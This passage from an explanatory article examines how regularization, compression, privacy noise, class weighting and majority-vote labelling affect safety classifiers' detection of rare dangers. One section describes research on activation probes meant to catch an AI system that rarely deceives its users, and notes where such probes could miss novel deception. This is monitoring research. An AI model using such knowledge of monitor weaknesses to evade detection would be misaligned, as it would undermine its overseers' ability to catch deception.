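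Real classifiers learn overlapping cues, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. A rare danger is easier to detect if it shares wording with common ones, because the model has estimated the weights for that wording from plenty of data. The risk of missing a danger is greatest when its warning signs resemble nothing else in the training set.

### James-Stein shrinkage and limited translation

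Statisticians met this trade-off long before neural networks. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered how to estimate three or more unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each. If the noise has variance 1 and the k measurements are z₁ to zₖ, their estimator multiplies every measurement by

1 − (k − 2) / Σzᵢ².

They proved that this gives a lower total expected squared error than leaving the measurements alone, whatever the true values are, but the guarantee covers only the total, not each measurement.

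In one example, nine quantities have a true value of 0 and a tenth has a true value of 5. Without shrinkage, each measurement has an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 10. James-Stein shrinkage cuts the total to about 8, but this 20% improvement hides a larger error for the unusual quantity. Its error rises to about 2.7, while the error for each of the other nine falls to about 0.6.

In the early 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed "limited translation" estimators to cap this loss. These shrink each measurement as before but never move it further than a set distance. With a limit of 0.5 in the example, the unusual quantity has an error of about 1.25 instead of 2.7. The ordinary quantities seldom reach the limit, so they keep nearly all of their improvement. The cap doesn't require knowing in advance which quantity is unusual, but it does require a separate measurement of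 each one. A classifier trained on only five examples of a danger, mixed in with everything else, has no such separate measurement.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing discourages confident predictions by softening the training labels. With K classes and a smoothing level α, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to α/K. For a two-class safety classifier with α = 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05.

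Label smoothing often improves accuracy, but it can make a model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch and varied only the smoothing level. They let each model decline to answer when its confidence was low, and measured how many images it could answer at a given error rate. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models had to answer nearly everything. But when only 1% of answers could be wrong on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed models could answer almost nothing.

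The cause lies in how smoothing changes the training signal. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes down the logit of the model's top class by an extra amount proportional to

α(1 − 1/K − P_error),

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the extra push is about 0.1 for a prediction that is certainly right and 0.01 for one that is 90% likely to be wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than mistakes do. Xia and colleagues could undo the damage after training by rescaling each image's logits according to their overall size, so the models had not lost the underlying information.

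Their experiments concern mistakes among many classes, whereas a safety classifier has to find rare members of one class. In a perfectly fitted two-class model, label smoothing at α = 0.1 turns a true probability p into a score of 0.9p + 0.05. This preserves the ranking but shrinks the differences between small probabilities. A conversation with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous scores 0.050009, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance scores 0.0509. The second is 100 times as likely to be dangerous, but its score is less than 2% higher, so a small fitting error can reverse their order.

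### Pruning and compression

Developers compress classifiers so that they need less memory and computing power. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet models at each of several pruning levels and compared accuracy class by class. Pruning 90% of the weights cut average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

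The mildest forms of compression had much less effect. A test at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. It flagged 68 after pruning 30% of the weights and 58 after storing weights in 16 bits, so there is little evidence of uneven harm from either. The most aggressive quantization, to 8-bit whole numbers, led to 119 flagged classes.

ImageNet's classes are roughly similar in size, so these results mostly concern difficult images rather than rare classes. The images on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed were hard even for the unpruned model, which classified 40% of them correctly. Human reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage from pruning may come from errors in the labels.

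In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested how pruning, or removing a network's weights, affects its recognition of rare conditions. They pruned two kinds of network trained on chest X-rays and skin images, using four methods and removing up to 95% of the weights. In the X-ray training data, the most common class has 44,625 images and the rarest has 88. With every method, it generally took less pruning for rarer conditions to lose a fifth of their average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. The researchers suggest that networks learn several redundant ways to recognize a common disease but few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to impair recognition of the rare one.

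Of the pruning methods compared, SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training error, best preserved performance on rare classes and sometimes improved it at low or moderate pruning. But the networks pruned with SNIP received further training afterwards, while those pruned by weight size or at random did not. The comparison therefore can't show how much of SNIP's advantage came from its choice of weights and how much from the extra training.

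Compression can damage a model's knowledge of common subjects more than its knowledge of rare ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models and asked them factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The models remained most accurate on well-known subjects, but in most cases they lost a larger share of what they had known about those subjects than about obscure ones. After mild layer removal, one model got wrong 19% of the questions about obscure subjects that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 38–40% for other subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Models may lose a smaller share of obscure facts because the ones they can recall are stored unusually well. A classifier that detects an obscure danger only weakly would not have that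 advantage.

Tests on safety classifiers also give mixed results. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) compares a guard model of 8 billion parameters with a heavily compressed one of 1.1 billion. With the compressed model, the F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.904 in English and from 0.871 to 0.782 in Hindi, but rose from 0.873 to 0.897 in Italian. The false positive rate at least roughly doubled in every language. In *SafeVision* (2025), an image classifier, quantizing the model's working memory to 4 bits reduced the score on one test set from 0.970 to 0.878 and raised it on another from 0.989 to 1.000.

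Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, to label prompts in seven categories of danger, and trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels. Self-harm was the scarcest category, with about 1,300 training examples. A small generative model's F1 was 0.14 lower than Llama Guard 3's on self-harm, but only 0.05 lower on average across the seven categories. DistilBERT, with an eighth as many parameters as the generative model, scored just 0.01 lower than Llama Guard 3 on self-harm. Neither scarcity nor the size of the smaller model determined the loss by itself. The test had only 100 self-harm prompts, so small differences could be due to chance.

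### Noise added for privacy

A developer who trains a classifier on users' conversations may want to ensure that nobody can extract those conversations from the finished model. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the model. That limit conflicts with learning a danger from only five examples, because each example must have a large effect.

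The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit the length of each example's gradient (the change to the model's weights computed from that example), which is called clipping, and then add random noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after cutting the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With it, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

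Clipping and noise together caused most of the loss of accuracy on 8s. With either one alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%. A batch of 256 training examples contained only two or three 8s. In private training, the average gradient for 8s reached a length of 170, compared with 23 for common digits, because the model was still getting the 8s wrong. Clipping reduced both to a length of 1, so the 8s lost the extra influence their errors would have given them, and the noise was nearly as large as their remaining contribution. Training for longer did not close the accuracy gap.

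Later work found that the harm does not always fall on the smallest group. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reported that private training lowered accuracy by 68 points on a rare class and 7 points on common classes in one test, but that minority groups did not consistently lose more accuracy in two datasets about people. Tuning can also reduce the accuracy gap between groups. In a comparison in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), the gap was 11.3 percentage points without privacy, 12.4 points with badly chosen private settings, and 11.8 points after tuning.

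A more basic reason to expect trouble with very rare examples is that a model has to memorize them if it has seen few similar ones, and privacy methods exist to prevent memorization. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a defence that removes the training examples a model is most likely to memorize. On coloured digits, the defence removed mainly examples from minority groups and reduced accuracy on those groups. The researchers also planted an example in the data and measured how much the trained model leaked about it. The leakage was 1.145 on their scale for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one.

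### When stronger regularization helps rare groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that whether developers should regularize less when they care about rare dangers depends on what the training minimizes. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most water birds appear over water, so a model can do well on average from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A second dataset, CelebA, has photographs of celebrities with blond or dark hair, and its smallest group is blond men.

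The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, with group distributionally robust optimization, or worst-group training, which minimizes the highest error among the groups. The method keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high errors during training. The table gives test accuracy with a standard penalty on the model's weights and with a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong.

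| Data and training objective | Average, standard penalty | Average, strong penalty | Worst group, standard penalty | Worst group, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average error | 97.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group error | 97.4% | 96.6% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, average error | 94.8% | 95.8% | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, worst-group error | 94.7% | 93.5% | 41.1% | 86.7% |

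With ordinary training on CelebA, the stronger penalty raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three. With worst-group training, the same penalty more than doubled worst-group accuracy.

Large networks can memorize their training data. With the standard penalty, the models got practically every training image right, including the 56 in the smallest group, so worst-group training had almost no errors left to correct. But memorizing those 56 images did not teach the models to recognize new water birds on land. A strong penalty makes memorization impossible, so the model has to get some training images wrong. Ordinary training puts these errors in the smallest group, where they barely affect the average. Worst-group training prevents this, so the model has to learn features that work for every group.

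Other forms of regularization can also help, but not every form helps every model. On a language task, a stronger penalty did not help BERT, but stopping the training early did. Early stopping combined with worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Small groups are still prone to overfitting, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the error of each group with n examples, which makes training focus more on small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

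For a safety classifier, worst-group training requires a developer to know the kinds of danger in advance and label the training examples by kind. It can't protect accuracy on a kind that nobody has listed. When a group has only five examples, one wrong label can dominate that group's error, and training will then give the most weight to fitting that wrong label.

### Class weights, focal loss and logit adjustment

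A simpler remedy is to multiply the training error of each dangerous example by a factor w. In the ridge example, a cue that appears in n dangerous conversations and no harmless ones then keeps wn/(wn + λ) of its weight. With w = 10 and a penalty of λ = 10, the cue seen five times keeps 83% instead of 33%. But the 32 coincidental cues, which also appeared only in dangerous examples, also keep 83%.

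Weighting helps less when a model has enough data and flexibility to learn the true probabilities. For a conversation with probability p of being dangerous, the score s that minimizes the weighted error satisfies

s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p).

In a perfect model, giving dangerous examples more weight in training raises every conversation's estimated odds of being dangerous by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, so the operator could get the same flags by lowering the threshold. Weighting improves the ranking only if it changes what an imperfect model learns.

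da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested class weights on a small text classifier. They weighted each category by the square root of the number of examples outside it divided by the number in it, up to a maximum of 12, which gives self-harm a weight of about 8. Without the weights, F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. Overall recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. The test used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so removing the weights may have done little more than make the classifier flag less.

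A rough check suggests that the weights also improved the ranking. If a developer kept the weighted classifier and discarded 46% of its flags at random, its false positive rate would be 9.0% and its recall about 26%, the same as without weights. Raising the threshold should work better than discarding flags at random, so the weighted classifier should catch more than the unweighted one at the same false positive rate. However, the test covers only one training run of one small model, and both classifiers' false positive rates are far above what a large platform could use.

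Weighting can also lower worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with showing the model every group equally often, which has much the same effect as weighting. Equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on the language task. Worst-group training did better on all three, reaching 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Fixed weights don't adjust for how hard each group is to learn, and on the language task the model appeared to concentrate on the rare group at the expense of others.

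Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. If the model assigns probability q to the correct label, the usual loss is −log q. Focal loss multiplies this by (1 − q)^γ, where γ is often 2. Suppose a training set has 100,000 harmless examples with q = 0.99 and ten dangerous ones with q = 0.1. The harmless examples contribute about 44 times as much to the total as the dangerous ones under the usual loss. With focal loss, the dangerous ones contribute about 190 times as much as the harmless ones.

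Focal loss gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong, so a developer doesn't need to know which dangers are rare. But mislabelled examples also look like errors and get the same extra weight, and the resulting scores are no longer accurate probabilities. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small classifier with a combination of the usual error and focal loss, and report that it matches or beats much larger ones on three datasets. This shows that a classifier trained partly with focal loss can perform well on average, but not how much focal loss contributed or how well the classifier detects rare dangers.

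Logit adjustment, which Aditya Menon and colleagues at Google described in 2020, corrects for how common each class is. The version applied after training subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. If one kind of danger makes up 10% of the training data and another 0.1%, the rarer one gains log 100, or about 4.6, relative to the other. This can change which danger the classifier predicts. With only two classes, safe and unsafe, it raises every conversation's log-odds of danger by the same amount, which again has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A second version, applied during training, makes the model separate rare classes by a wider margin and can change the ranking. With either version, an operator has to convert the scores back to the platform's true base rates before applying the cost rule.

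### Training with a handful of dangerous examples

All of these methods shift emphasis among examples the developer already has. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked what to do when developers have plenty of harmless examples but almost no dangerous ones. They had in mind an AI system that deceives its users so rarely that developers have caught it only a few times.

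They trained probes to recognize spam emails and to recognize when a model gave an answer that contradicted what it had said under neutral questioning. For each number of positive examples (spam or dishonest answers), they compared a balanced training set with one that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated the experiments with ten random selections of data. The table gives the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

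| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised recall by 9.3 percentage points on email spam and 3.4 points on honesty. A likely reason is that many boundaries can separate five spam emails from five ordinary ones, and training on 1,750 ordinary emails rules out most of the boundaries that would cause false alarms. Two of the four probe families also weighted the examples so that positives and negatives had equal total influence. The results therefore support adding negatives together with class weights, but don't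 show that an unweighted probe would benefit as much.

The advantage did not carry over to spam text messages, where the extra negatives reduced the email probes' recall in both ranges. With 1 to 10 positives, AUROC rose slightly while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell, so a developer who watched only AUROC would have wrongly concluded that the extra negatives helped. The extra emails may have taught the probes what ordinary email looks like rather than what spam looks like.

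Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five leading types of probe, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives to 10 or 20 times the original made performance worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes probably began to learn the generator's style.

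The best number of synthetic examples depended on the probe. One type, which reads a sparse set of features extracted from the activations, kept improving up to 20 times the original number. Another, which compares each input with the average positive and the average negative, got much worse, perhaps because repetitive examples skew the average. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help, but larger numbers did not help consistently. In moderate numbers, synthetic examples therefore transferred somewhat better than extra negatives.

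Probes on larger language models generally needed fewer positive examples, although some smaller models needed fewer than larger ones. This is encouraging for monitoring advanced systems, but the probes were detecting spam, a familiar concept that any current language model represents well. The researchers also kept only cases in which the model could give the right answer. A new kind of deception may have no clear representation, and a model asked to generate examples of it may produce variations on the few it was given.

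The 1% false positive rate in these tests is also high for a large platform. At that rate, the example platform would flag 100,000 harmless conversations a day, ten times as many as its current classifier does. If the gain on email spam carried over in full, a classifier trained with the extra negatives would catch about nine more of the platform's 100 dangerous conversations without adding to those false alarms. To find out whether any of the nine were of a rare kind, the developer would need to test the classifier on examples of that kind that it wasn't trained on. With five such examples in total, each one held back for testing removes a fifth of those available for training.

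## Labelling by majority vote

A developer with only five examples of a rare danger loses them if the people who label the data mark them as safe. Companies usually pay several people, called raters or annotators, to judge each item, and then use the majority vote as its label. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most labelling tasks use three to five raters per item.

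If most raters overlook a danger, its label is "safe", and a classifier trained on the labels learns to let it through. A test set labelled the same way does not reveal the mistake. Suppose a test set contains 100 dangerous messages and the majority recognizes 16 of them. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly has a measured recall of 100%, although it catches only 16 dangers. A better classifier that flags all 100 appears to raise 84 false alarms.

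### The arithmetic of voting

If each of n raters independently flags an item with probability p, the chance that at least k of them flag it is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of n. Suppose each of five raters spots a subtle danger 30% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items. The table shows three voting rules, with the resulting labels for a collection of 100,000 items, 100 of them dangerous.

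| Flags needed | Dangerous items caught | Harmless items wrongly labelled | Correct / false "dangerous" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 9.6% | 83 / 9,598 |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 0.38% | 47 / 384 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16% | 0.008% | 16 / 8 |

The any-rater rule finds five times as many dangers as the majority rule, but 99% of its "dangerous" labels are wrong. Two thirds of the majority rule's "dangerous" labels are right, but it misses 84 dangers. These misses matter most when the collection contains few examples of a danger. With only five examples, the majority rule has a 41% chance of labelling them all safe, compared with 4% for the two-vote rule.

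Majority voting improves recall when each rater spots a danger more than half the time. Five raters who each spot a danger 70% of the time catch 84% of cases by majority vote. If each rater spots a danger less than half the time, adding raters lowers recall. Eleven raters who each spot a danger 30% of the time catch only 8% of cases by majority vote.

The formula assumes that raters miss different items. If all five recognize the same 30% of dangers and none recognizes the rest, every voting rule catches 30%. Requiring fewer votes therefore helps only if some raters notice dangers that others miss.

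### How much raters disagree

Aroyo and colleagues collected far more votes than usual by asking 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems in each conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". They removed 19 raters for poor work and compared the majority verdict of the other 104 with a safety expert's label, which a panel of five experts had checked.

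The expert and majority labels differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. With 104 raters per conversation, chance probably decided few of the votes, so a larger panel would not have removed the disagreement. However, the experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so part of the disagreement may come from a stricter reading of policy rather than a better ability to recognise danger.

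An earlier study measured how much disagreement is mere inconsistency. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Raters had judged some of the comments twice. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), so

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

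Raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that split them about 60 to 40, which puts p, the chance that a single rating is a slip, at about 18%. Correcting for these slips changes the 60–40 split to roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement between raters was stable.

The researchers then compared a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label with each rater's stable opinion. Its recall was 49%, so about half of all stable judgments that a comment was toxic came from people the majority had outvoted. A different way of estimating the slips put recall at 62%, so the exact share is uncertain. Under the same test, a real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 83% to 50%. Majority labels did much better on a task with clear answers, choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word, where the hypothetical classifier agreed with 99.7% of raters'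 stable answers.

### When a minority vote is evidence of danger

Raters disagree because they make mistakes, hold different values or know different things. A flag is evidence of danger only if raters give it to dangerous items more often than to harmless ones. In the five-rater example, a dangerous item is 3.9 times as likely as a harmless item to get exactly one flag. If 1 item in 1,000 is dangerous, a single flag raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the flag was a random mistake, equally likely on any item, the chance stays at 0.1%.

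A lone flag is much stronger evidence of danger when the rater has relevant expertise. Suppose one of the five is a virologist who spots 90% of dangerous requests about viruses, while the other four each spot 5%. Each of the five wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. If only the virologist flags a request, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 3.8%, but a majority vote still labels it safe. The lack of flags from the other four hardly lowers that chance, because they would probably have missed the danger.

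Differences in values are harder to interpret. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Their higher rate of flagging could mean that they recognize threats that others miss or that they object to milder language.

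Annotators who seem to differ in values sometimes differ in knowledge. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite a study of tweets about gangs in which experts from the communities concerned, drawing on their own experience, judged the tweets differently from graduate students. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting silences minority groups by treating their disagreement as noise. That objection is strongest for harassment and hate speech, where the people affected may understand a remark best. Whether instructions for making a poison would work is a factual question, and the minority whose judgment matters most there is people who know chemistry.

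Asking raters the same question twice helps distinguish slips from stable opinions, but it doesn't show whether raters disagree because they have different values or because some know more than others. To find that out, a developer needs test items whose danger someone has established independently of the vote.

### Keeping the raters separate

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took the majority vote after training instead of before it. Their model had a shared core and a separate output for each rater, and it labelled each post by the majority of the predicted votes. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. Its F1 was 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels, but its recall was lower, at 60.0% against 68.8%. A developer who chose by F1 would have picked the model that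 missed more hate speech, although requiring fewer predicted votes to flag a post might have caught some of it.

The predicted votes were also more split on hate speech that the model missed than on posts that it correctly passed as harmless. Their variance, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.141 on the missed hate speech and 0.040 on the harmless posts. A platform could therefore recheck posts judged harmless on a split vote. The test counted misses against the majority label, so it can't show whether split votes also reveal hate speech that most raters overlooked.

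Rare categories are difficult for this method because each output learns directly from only one rater's labels. In a set of Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for emotions, only 1.6% of labels were positive for fear, and some raters had no positive examples to learn from. The multi-output model's F1 for fear was 55.0%, compared with 59.0% for a model trained on majority labels. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the multi-output model scored slightly higher, 58.6% to 57.7%. The results varied enough between runs that neither difference is reliable.

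*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose whose votes count. Its model predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws many juries that fit the description and returns the median verdict. The training data were 107,620 comments from the survey of 17,280 people, with five ratings per comment. Raters disagreed with one another 36% of the time.

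Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Their juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset and changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. This shows that the choice of raters affects the decisions, but not that the changed decisions were better. A jury can also include only people who labelled the data, so it cannot include a virologist if no virologist labelled any.

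### Language models as raters

Some developers now use language models to label training data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 1.19 million examples, some human-labelled and others synthetic. Several Qwen models judged each unlabelled item, and their vote set the label. The voted labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a small set of items.

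Labelling by majority vote among models makes large datasets affordable, but models from one family are likely to miss the same dangers. If five models miss the same danger, their vote is no better than one model's. Smaller models can learn these errors from the labels they are trained on. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained theirs on Llama Guard 3's labels, so those models learned to label as safe whatever Llama Guard 3 missed.

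A language model could instead predict how people's opinions would divide. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, includes 990 conversations from Aroyo and colleagues' project, with an average of 72 responses per question. Even a perfect simulation would miss the dangers that the raters missed, but it would preserve the minority votes that are lost when responses are reduced to a single label.

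### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses regularization and requires consensus. Users write notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system selects good notes rather than detecting dangers, but the trade-off is similar, because a misleading post stays uncorrected when a good note fails to qualify.

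Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model. It predicts rater u's rating of note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on one axis of opinion, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, which measures how helpful people find it beyond what leniency and shared opinion explain. X displayed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40.

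Fitting the model minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors and two penalties: 0.15 times the square of μ and of each iᵤ and iₙ, and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty on a note's score is five times as large as the penalty on a factor of the same size, the model accounts for ratings by shared opinion where possible, rather than by a high note score.

Suppose two notes each receive ten ratings of 1, so a simple average would give both a perfect rating. The model would expect 0.5 from each rater, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to account for. If all ten raters of the first note have fᵤ = 1, the best fit attributes 0.42 of that difference to shared opinion and only 0.08 to the note's score, so X doesn't display the note. The score would still be 0.08 with a thousand such raters. If five raters of the second note have fᵤ = 1 and five have fᵤ = −1, shared opinion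 can't explain their agreement, so the note's score is 0.49 and X displays it.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because they valued precision over recall. They argued that displaying poor notes would endanger the community and the company's reputation. Their surveys give some support for this caution. People who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a simple rule that 84% of ratings must be "helpful". However, the researchers also used that survey to select their algorithm, which may have inflated the chosen algorithm's result, and a later survey found a reduction of 26%. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

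A drawback is that X displays few notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model with the same penalties to 212.9 million ratings from a June 2026 release. X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes they analysed. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites a finding that 91% of posts with proposed notes never had a note rated "helpful". These figures don't measure recall, because many proposed notes don't deserve display.

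Simulations can measure recall because the researcher decides which notes are helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), more than 80% of helpful notes went unpublished when raters varied widely in leniency. That result depends on the simulated raters, but real notes also go unpublished for reasons other than quality. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of Greek-script notes were published, and traced most of the shortfall from the global rate to a lack of ratings. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.68%, close to the global rate.

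Andreou and Sirivianos also found a second axis of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on this second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may actually be less helpful. The researchers found that adding a second axis to the model would not get them published under the current rule, because their scores would still be low.

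Requiring consensus doesn't prevent organized voting either. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a displayed note unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the campaign caused this. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found more broadly that notes that disappeared after being displayed would have scored higher without the ratings of people whose views differed from those of the notes' usual supporters.

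Requiring broad agreement is defensible for a public correction that millions may read, but it would be a poor way to label dangers that only specialists recognize. If the model treated virologists as a group with a shared opinion, it would attribute their agreement about a danger mostly to that opinion, as it did with the ten one-sided ratings in the example, and give the danger a low score.

### Alternatives to the majority label

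A soft label records the share of raters who flagged an item, so one flag in five becomes 0.2 instead of "safe". The classifier learns to predict that share, and the operator can decide later how large a minority is enough to flag an item. In the five-rater example, subtle dangers would have an average label of 0.30 and harmless items 0.02.

The share of raters who notice a danger is a poor measure of its severity. If 40% of raters flag a crude joke and 30% recognize a disguised request for help with a weapon, a label based on these shares ranks the joke higher. Any threshold low enough to catch the request also flags the joke. Gordon and colleagues add that raw shares include raters' accidental errors, and that a platform must still make one decision about each item, however well it predicts how raters will split.

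Another option is a separate class for contested cases. Qwen3Guard, from Qwen Team, uses the label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the platform's policy. Few examples had this label, so the team created more. They split the data in half and, on each half, trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then judged the other half, and the team labelled an item "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

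Changing that ratio acts much like moving a threshold, so the new class is largely a band of borderline scores. It may not match the items on which people disagree, and a danger that both models overlook is still labelled safe. Still, the class lets an operator choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The largest model's F1 on prompts from the Aegis benchmark was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0% across seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a competing model, PolyGuard.

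Experts can settle contested labels, and ordinary raters can help choose which items the experts read. In the collection of 100,000 items, about 9,700 have at least one flag. An expert who read all of these and made no mistakes would correctly label 83 of the 100 dangers and remove all the false flags. Reading only items with two or more flags would cut the work to about 430 items, but the expert would find only 47 dangers. Neither method finds a danger that all five raters missed.

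Under the cost rule, the number of votes required should also depend on how severe the danger is. Suppose 1 item in 100,000 is dangerous, and each rater spots 30% of dangers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless items, as before. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, an item needs three flags out of five. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, two flags are enough, and if it is as bad as 100,000, one is enough. A platform could therefore require a majority for insults and act on one vote for biological weapons.

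A rule that flags an item on a single "unsafe" vote is vulnerable to careless raters. Some of the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed had given every conversation the same label. One rater who always answered "unsafe" would make the rule flag everything. Even with careful raters, most flags raised by only one person are false, so training on them would teach the classifier to raise false alarms. For severe dangers, it is safer to send any item with at least one "unsafe" vote to an expert and train on the expert's label.

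## Scoring long inputs

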